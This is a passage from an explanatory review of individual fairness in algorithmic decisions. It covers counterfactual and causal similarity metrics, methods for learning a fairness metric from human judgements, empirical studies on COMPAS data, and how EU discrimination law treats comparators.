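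The third objection is that a similarity metric depends on prior moral judgements. Fleisher describes two universities. One uses software that has learned from past admissions to favour white applicants. This preference predicts success accurately because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. The other adds points to Black applicants' test scores to allow for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation, so it treats a white applicant who scored 1400 and a Black applicant who scored 1250 as similar. Each university can produce a metric under which it treats similar people similarly, so similarity alone cannot show why the first is worse.

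A causal notion does better on this pair. The first university resembles a lender who scores Ana below Ben, although they have the same figures. This widens the gap between Ana and Carl, and so violates counterfactual fairness. The second resembles a lender who adds points for Ana's group, which counterfactual fairness can require. Counterfactual fairness also sets the number of points at 15, since adding 20 would put Ana ahead of Carl.

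But adding 15 points assumes that none of the effects of group membership should count against Ana. If the lender may count some of them, as path-specific fairness allows, the right addition is 2 points when her counterpart is Dan and zero when it is Ben. Choosing among the three numbers takes a moral judgement. When a metric is learned from examples, whoever supplies the examples makes that judgement, and giving the model Ana and Carl as a comparable pair already decides which number applies to her.

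Fleisher's last objection is that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. An admissions committee cannot decide between two applicants with equal grades and test scores, Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Claire then retakes the test and scores 20 points higher, but the committee is still undecided. If it had thought the two exactly equal before, the extra points should have broken the tie.

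Fleisher turns this into a problem for metrics by adding an ideal applicant, Alice. Indecision between Bridget and Claire suggests that they are equally far from Alice, both before and after Claire's retake. But Claire's higher score brings her closer to Alice, so no metric can assign three distances that meet all these conditions.

Counterfactual fairness avoids the difficulty because it requires only that counterfactual twins receive the same treatment. It doesn't require deciding how much volunteering is worth in science prizes, or how much savings are worth in salary. A causal fair metric requires such decisions for any two people who are not twins. A learned metric produces a number for any pair, whether or not their qualities can be measured on a common scale, so the number is no evidence that they can.

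The argument assumes that a fairness metric must reproduce the committee's preferences. If the metric only limits how differently the committee may treat two people, it can place Bridget and Claire a small distance apart and leave the choice open. Incommensurability seems more troubling for the choice between matching Ana with Dan and matching her with Carl. Matching her with Carl prioritizes undoing the effects of unequal pay, while matching her with Dan gives more weight to what she can afford to repay. Someone torn between these aims would probably still be torn if Ana's salary were slightly higher.

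### Whether the appeal to similarity is circular

The legal scholar Peter Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* that equality is circular, because one has to decide what makes people equal before one can argue for treating them equally. Álvarez and Ruggieri apply this to discrimination testing and conclude that similarity is circular too. Fleisher similarly notes that judges may all accept the maxim that like cases deserve like treatment but disagree about whether two cases are alike, which is usually what the parties are disputing.

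The charge is convincing if a lender simply declares that Ana is like Carl. Asked why, the lender might say that the pay gap should not reduce her chance of a loan. But then the lender has already decided that she should have the same chance as Carl, and calling the two similar adds no further reason. The same is true of a lender who declares that Ana is like Ben because only present finances matter.

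A causal notion of similarity is less circular because it separates the moral premise from the choice of comparator. Before knowing who will benefit, a lender can adopt the rule that no effect of group membership should count. The equations then determine the comparator, even if the lender would prefer someone else. If half of the salary gap came from region, for instance, the rule would no longer match Ana with Carl. The lender still has to defend the rule without appealing to similarity.

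Consistency also limits what a lender can do once it has chosen a rule. A lender that matches Ana with Carl because employers underpaid her cannot ignore the same underpayment when the next member of her group applies. Fleisher accepts this use of individual fairness, to collect moral judgements and detect decisions that conflict with them. A learned metric can do the same on a larger scale, but training a model on people's judgements gives no new reason to agree with them.

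## Similarity judged by people, and its acceptance by those affected

A lender who wants a metric to follow people's judgements has to decide what to ask them. Many people could say whether Ana is more like Dan or Carl, or whether the lender should treat two applicants alike, but few could write down a formula for the distance between Ana and Dan.

### Asking for distances

*Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) relies on an arbiter, a fair-minded person who knows the task and recognises similar people without having to explain how. The arbiter answers two kinds of question. Comparisons, such as "Is Ana closer to Carl or to Dan?", are fairly easy. Numerical questions, such as "How far is Ana from Dan, on a scale from 0 to 1?", are hard, and staying consistent gets harder as the number of answers grows. Ilvento therefore replaces most of the numerical questions with comparisons.

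The method depends on the fact that underestimating a distance never leads a lender to violate the Lipschitz condition. It takes one person r as a reference point and estimates the distance between any two others as

|d(r, x) − d(r, y)|,

where d is the arbiter's own metric. By the triangle inequality, this estimate cannot exceed the true distance. Suppose Ana is the reference point and the arbiter puts Carl 0.1 from her and Dan 0.5. The estimate for Carl and Dan is then 0.4. If Ben is also 0.5 from Ana, the estimate for Ben and Dan is zero, even if the arbiter thinks them very different. Using several reference points and keeping the largest estimate for each pair reduces this loss.

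With 1,000 applicants there are 499,500 pairs, but sorting everyone by distance from Ana takes only about 10,000 comparisons. The arbiter then gives numerical distances for some of the people along the sorted list. Everyone between two people at nearly the same distance gets the same estimate. For a fixed rounding error α, the number of distances the arbiter must give grows only with the logarithm of the number of applicants, and no estimate exceeds the arbiter's distance by more than α. At ten seconds each, the 10,000 comparisons would still take about 28 hours, and every further reference point needs another sort. To cover new applicants, Ilvento assumes that a model can learn to predict whether someone lies within a given distance of a reference point.

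The guarantee also assumes a single arbiter, or several who always agree, whose opinions do not change and whose comparisons are consistent with the numerical distances they give. A relaxed version allows small errors and lets the arbiter say that a comparison is too close to decide, but it still assumes that all the answers are based on one metric.

Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, do not try to reconstruct the metric. They ask a panel for the distances between randomly chosen pairs and use the answers to limit differences in treatment on average. A predictor f satisfies their condition, metric multifairness, if

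average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over S ≤ average of d(x, x′) over S + τ

for every set of pairs S in a chosen collection, where τ is a small tolerance. One such set might pair members of Ana's group who have savings above 10 with people outside it who have the same job tenure. The panel's answers can be noisy as long as they are right on average, and the metric can take any form.

The number of answers needed grows with

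log(number of sets) / (γτ²),

where γ is the smallest share of sampled pairs that any set contains. With a million sets, each containing at least 5 per cent of the pairs, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5 per cent risk of failure, the formula gives about 34,000 answers before constant factors. That is small compared with the number of pairs in a large population, but not for a panel. Protecting many more sets costs little, since a million times as many would not quite double the figure. Halving the tolerance would quadruple it.

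The choice of sets determines how much protection this gives. Kim and colleagues warn that if the sets only compare whole racial groups, a lender could treat unqualified members of one group better than qualified members of another. With narrower sets, the condition also limits how differently most pairs of individuals can be treated. If the average distance in a set is 0.02 and the tolerance is 0.03, the two predictions differ by no more than the pair's distance plus 0.1 for at least half of the pairs. But the condition doesn't identify which pairs these are, so Ana could not use it to show that the lender had treated her and Carl alike.

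### Asking who deserves the same treatment

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, use stakeholders' judgments about pairs of people instead of distances. For each pair, a stakeholder chooses one of four answers: the two people should get the same treatment, the first should do at least as well as the second, the second should do at least as well as the first, or neither person's treatment should constrain the other's. A metric cannot express the one-sided answers. For example, someone might think that Ana should do at least as well as Ben, because she earned the same salary despite greater obstacles, but not object if she does better.

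Stakeholders need not agree with each other, or even be consistent. Training searches for the most accurate classifier that keeps violations within two limits, γ and η. The method ignores any gap in probabilities up to γ. η limits the average excess over γ, weighted by the share of stakeholders who asked for each constraint. Suppose 60 per cent of stakeholders say that Ana should do at least as well as Carl, but the lender approves Ana with probability 0.6 and Carl with probability 0.8. If γ is 0.1, the gap of 0.2 exceeds it by 0.1, and the pair contributes 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 to the total.

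Jung and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds a classifier nearly as accurate as the best one within these limits, if it can call on a program that solves ordinary classification problems. They also prove that, given enough data, the average violation on new pairs will be close to the average on the judged pairs. The number of people and judged pairs needed grows roughly in line with the complexity of the classifiers considered. As with metric multifairness, the average violation can be low even if the violation for one pair is serious.

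A learned representation can also use pairwise judgements. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, collect them in a fairness graph, which links people whom judges consider equally deserving. Training then gives each person x_i a vector z_i that minimises

(1 − γ) Σ ‖z_i − z_j‖² W^X_ij + γ Σ ‖z_i − z_j‖² W^F_ij.

The weights W^X are large for people with similar records, and W^F is 1 for people linked in the fairness graph. The parameter γ sets how much the graph counts relative to the records. Nobody has to judge how similar new applicants are to other people, because the trained model computes the applicants' vectors from their records. The formula only penalises distance between linked people, so it doesn't guarantee how close any pair will be.

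Lahoti and colleagues think judges can often compare people within a group but not across groups. Their method then has judges rank each group separately, and it links people who fall in the same band of their own group's ranking. This is the rank matching described earlier, with the judges' rankings in place of recorded salaries.

The method can work with few judgements. On artificial data, linking 0.17 per cent of pairs was enough to give linked people in a test set consistent predictions about 90 per cent of the time. However, those judgements came from a pair of statistical models and contained no contradictions. With real ratings of American neighbourhoods, consistency was 59 per cent using a tenth of the ratings and 68 per cent using all of them.

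### What participants said

Several studies with human participants have used COMPAS, a dataset of Florida criminal records. Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, recruited 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury, and kept the 20 who passed attention and speed checks. Each participant rated on a five-point scale how likely each of 200 defendants was to reoffend, and said whether the defendant should get bail.

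These participants disagreed widely about bail. On average, they granted it to 18.9 per cent of the defendants they thought extremely likely to reoffend, but one participant granted it to 76.5 per cent of them and others granted it to none. The researchers counted two defendants as similar if they received the same risk rating, and trained metrics on 140 defendants to predict the ratings of the other 60. The learned metrics were significantly better than Euclidean distance at identifying which of two defendants was closer to a third, but only slightly better at predicting a defendant's rating from similar defendants.

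In a separate test with the COMPAS tool's own scores, the metrics learned by Wang and colleagues did modestly better than Euclidean distance, although they report beating it "by a large margin". Across four versions of the test, Euclidean distance got 31 to 40 per cent of comparisons wrong and the learned metrics 29 to 39 per cent. The largest improvement was from 35 to 30 per cent, and the standard deviations were about 3 to 6 points.

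Participants also earned a bonus for each bail decision that matched whether the defendant had reoffended. This encouraged them to predict well, so the metrics probably reflect their beliefs about risk more than their views on fairness. Someone could think two defendants equally likely to reoffend and still believe a court should treat them differently. The study did not use the metrics to train a classifier.

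Jung and colleagues showed 43 undergraduates 50 random pairs of defendants each and asked directly whether the two defendants in each pair should receive equal predictions. The records included race, so a student who believed that the police watch minorities more closely could discount a Black defendant's prior offences. Their answers produced 1,432 constraints, an average of about 33 per student.

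Enforcing these answers raised the classifier's error rate from 32 per cent without constraints to 50 per cent, no better than chance, under the strictest constraints. Some students' constraints allowed large reductions in unfairness for a small loss of accuracy, while for others accuracy fell almost in proportion to the reduction in unfairness. The number of constraints explained only part of this difference. Among students who chose about 16, error rates still varied by nearly 8 percentage points at the same tolerance. When Jung and colleagues pooled everyone's answers, they could keep the original accuracy if they allowed constraints to be violated by about 25 per cent on average. These results come from the records used for training, so they don't show how well the constraints would carry over to new defendants.

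The most recent of these studies, *Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026), separates two questions that the others combine: which people are similar, and how large a difference in treatment is acceptable. Ten annotators first judged 500 pairs of Black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of their agreement, was 0.55 for the Black pairs and 0.51 for the white pairs, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This moderate agreement falls well short of the unanimity that Ilvento's method assumes.

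Shah fitted a metric to the majority answers for each population. Another 60 people, 30 Black and 30 white, then judged whether the gap in risk scores was acceptable for pairs that were similar under the metric. Black respondents accepted 42 per cent of the gaps and white respondents 50 per cent. The median Black respondent was as likely to accept as to reject a gap of 0.039, and the median white respondent a gap of 0.063.

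Shah concludes that the data do not establish this apparent difference between the groups. With another way of summarising each person's answers, the bootstrap interval for the difference (a range estimated by resampling the data) ran from −0.035 to 0.075, which includes zero. Each panel also judged only defendants of its own race, so even a clear difference could have come from the defendants' records instead of the respondents' standards.

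Shah then trained models with these tolerances and with looser ones of 0.10. In the table, a violation is a pair of similar defendants whose scores differ by more than the panels' tolerance. The Brier loss is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. A model that predicted 0.5 for everybody would have a Brier loss of 0.25.

| Method | Violations (%) | Accuracy (%) | Brier loss |
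|---|---|---|---|
| Limit proportional to distance, tolerance 0.10 | 22.1 | 68.1 | 0.211 |
| Limit proportional to distance, panels' tolerances | 3.4 | 67.2 | 0.218 |
| Fixed limit for similar pairs, tolerance 0.10 | 31.2 | 67.9 | 0.210 |
| Fixed limit for similar pairs, panels' tolerances | 16.1 | 67.8 | 0.212 |
| First model, scores shrunk towards 0.5 by a factor of ten | 0.0 | 68.1 | 0.244 |

Using people's answers about tolerance reduced violations and slightly lowered accuracy. However, Shah replaced two of the features on the cards, the defendant's sex and the severity of the charge, with two of the COMPAS tool's scores in the models and kept the same weights. The annotators never judged similarity using those scores, as Shah makes clear, so the low violation rates are not evidence that the models treat people as the annotators wanted.

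The last row shows that a violation count can be misleading by itself. Shrinking the scores turns 0.3 and 0.7 into 0.48 and 0.52. All the gaps become small enough to pass, but a court that labels everyone above 0.5 as high risk would make exactly the same decisions. A panel that objected to the original decisions would have the same reasons to object.

### When panels disagree

Satisfying two panels at once can require much larger changes to scores than satisfying either alone. In an example from Shah, four people have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One panel wants the first two people to be within 1/6 of each other, and likewise the last two. A lender can achieve this by moving each score by 1/12. Another panel wants only the middle two to be within 1/6, which also takes moves of 1/12. To satisfy both panels, the lender has to reduce the gap between the highest and lowest scores from 1 to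 1/2, which means moving each of those two scores by 1/4.

Shah proves that with n people, the largest change needed to satisfy every panel can be up to n − 1 times the largest that any single panel would require. The worst cases need long chains of people linked by alternating panels and very small tolerances, so the increase should be smaller in a typical dispute. But a majority vote avoids the increase only by overruling somebody. In the loan example, a majority that matched Ana with Ben would settle the metric without answering those who think she should be compared with Carl.

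### Who was asked

Experts may know what a record means, as in Lahoti and colleagues' example of a recruiter who knows that researchers in programming languages collect fewer citations than equally strong researchers in machine learning. A public panel can show which differences in treatment a society tolerates. The people affected by a decision can object to a comparison that experts and the public find natural. The studies that collected people's judgments drew mostly on the public.

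| Study | Who answered | What they judged | Connection to the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 20 people who had served on a jury | Risk of reoffending and bail | Some experience of courts |
| Jung and colleagues | 43 undergraduates | Whether two defendants should get equal predictions | Not affected by the tool |
| Shah, first stage | 10 annotators | Whether two defendants are similar | None specified |
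| Shah, second stage | 30 Black and 30 white online participants | Whether a gap in scores is acceptable | Same race as the defendants |
| Lahoti and colleagues | Current and past residents | Crime and safety in their own neighbourhood | Live or have lived in the places rated |

Jung and colleagues say that their students were not affected stakeholders, and suggest that a serious application to COMPAS might ask prison inmates. Shah's Black respondents were the same race as the defendants they judged, but Shah did not select them for having faced a risk assessment. The residents come closest to being affected, but they were reviewing their neighbourhoods on a website and did not know that researchers would use their star ratings to decide which places an algorithm should treat alike. Lahoti and colleagues add that residents tend to think well of their own area's safety, which may bias the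 graph in favour of Black neighbourhoods.

For COMPAS, Lahoti and colleagues built the fairness graph from the tool vendor's risk scores, ranked within each racial group. They considered it almost impossible for a person to compare Black defendants with others without importing historical bias. The resulting graph contains no human judgements of similarity, whether from the public, experts or defendants.

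None of these studies asked people whether they would accept a causal or counterfactual comparison, so they provide no direct evidence that affected groups endorse one. Some of the designs could not have produced such evidence. Shah's cards left out race, and every pair came from a single racial group. If Ana's panel worked the same way, nobody would compare her with Ben, Dan or Carl, who are outside her group. Jung and colleagues' format does allow such comparisons, because participants could see race and adjust for it, but a student's answer does not show whether the student made that adjustment.

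Alvarez and Ruggieri propose that stakeholders and domain experts should help draw the causal model used in a discrimination test. They argue that a graph can help people discuss a contested idea such as discrimination, because it sets out each assumption for others to dispute. In their loan experiment they wrote the equations themselves, so the experiment does not show what graph bank customers would have drawn or whether they would have accepted the result.

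To test this directly, researchers could show people in Ana's position the records of Ben, Dan and Carl, explain what each comparison assumes about her pay, and ask which comparisons they would accept as a basis for the decision. They would also have to ask people in the positions of the three men, because a lender with a limited budget may refuse one of them if it approves Ana.

### What a court would accept

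Whether Ana finds a comparison fair is a separate question from whether she could use it to bring a claim. Álvarez and Ruggieri, computer scientists who draw on legal scholarship, explain that under EU law someone alleging discrimination has to show less favourable treatment on the ground of a protected characteristic. The law covers both direct discrimination, in which the decision-maker uses the characteristic itself, and indirect discrimination, in which the decision-maker uses an apparently neutral feature that carries information about the characteristic. The closest American equivalent of indirect discrimination is disparate impact.

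The complainant first needs prima facie evidence, enough for a judge to presume discrimination unless the decision-maker rebuts it. The burden of proof then moves to the decision-maker. In principle, nothing can justify direct discrimination. A decision-maker can justify indirect discrimination by showing that the rule serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate, which courts assess case by case.

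Ana's lender looks only at salary and savings, so she would probably have to argue indirect discrimination. Even if a court accepted Carl as her comparator, the lender could reply that it has a legitimate interest in being repaid. Counterfactual fairness allows no such justification, because it counts any difference between the decisions for Ana and her twin as a violation. Path-specific fairness is closer to the legal test, since it can exempt effects that a court would regard as justified.

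Álvarez and Ruggieri say a comparator can be real or hypothetical, so Ana would not lose just because nobody in the lender's files matched her twin. That still leaves open which features to change when imagining a comparator. Ben is a hypothetical applicant from outside her group with the same salary and savings. To use Carl as the comparator instead, Ana would have to persuade the court to adjust her salary for what employers had done.

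Álvarez and Ruggieri find some support for the adjusted comparator in the work of legal scholars who argue that EU law aims at substantive equality, which means changing unequal conditions as well as treating people alike under them. They note that this aim seems not to extend to American law. The US Supreme Court's 2020 test for workplace sex discrimination, which changes one thing at a time, also seems to fit Ben better than Carl.

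Alvarez and Ruggieri emphasise that courts also expect evidence that rules out chance. A comparison between one complainant and one twin cannot provide it, so their method compares groups of people around the complainant and around the twin, and calculates a confidence interval. The interval allows for chance variation in the decisions but not for mistakes in the equations, and a lender's lawyers would surely question the equations. Alvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge that causal methods from machine learning have yet to be used outside academic circles. They also point out that non-discrimination law recognises claims based on several attributes only if the complainant proves discrimination on each attribute separately. A non-white woman whose disadvantage appears only when the two attributes are combined may therefore have no claim, even with good statistical evidence.

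The rules on protected attributes make it harder for a lender to prevent such claims. According to Álvarez and Ruggieri, EU law does not currently allow a model to take a protected attribute as an input. Adding 15 points to the scores of Ana's group, as counterfactual fairness requires in the loan example, would use the attribute as an input, and an applicant like Ben could complain of direct discrimination. Some scholars would also count it as direct discrimination when a model infers the attribute from other features. That could affect a learned representation that reconstructs group membership to correct for it.

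One possible solution, suggested by Kim and colleagues, is to give the people who design the metric access to protected attributes that the lender's model does not receive. A regulator could then take Ana's group into account when judging who is similar to her, and an auditor could do the same when checking past decisions. But the lender's model still could not distinguish Ana from Ben, so it could treat Ana like Carl only if it treated Ben like Carl too.
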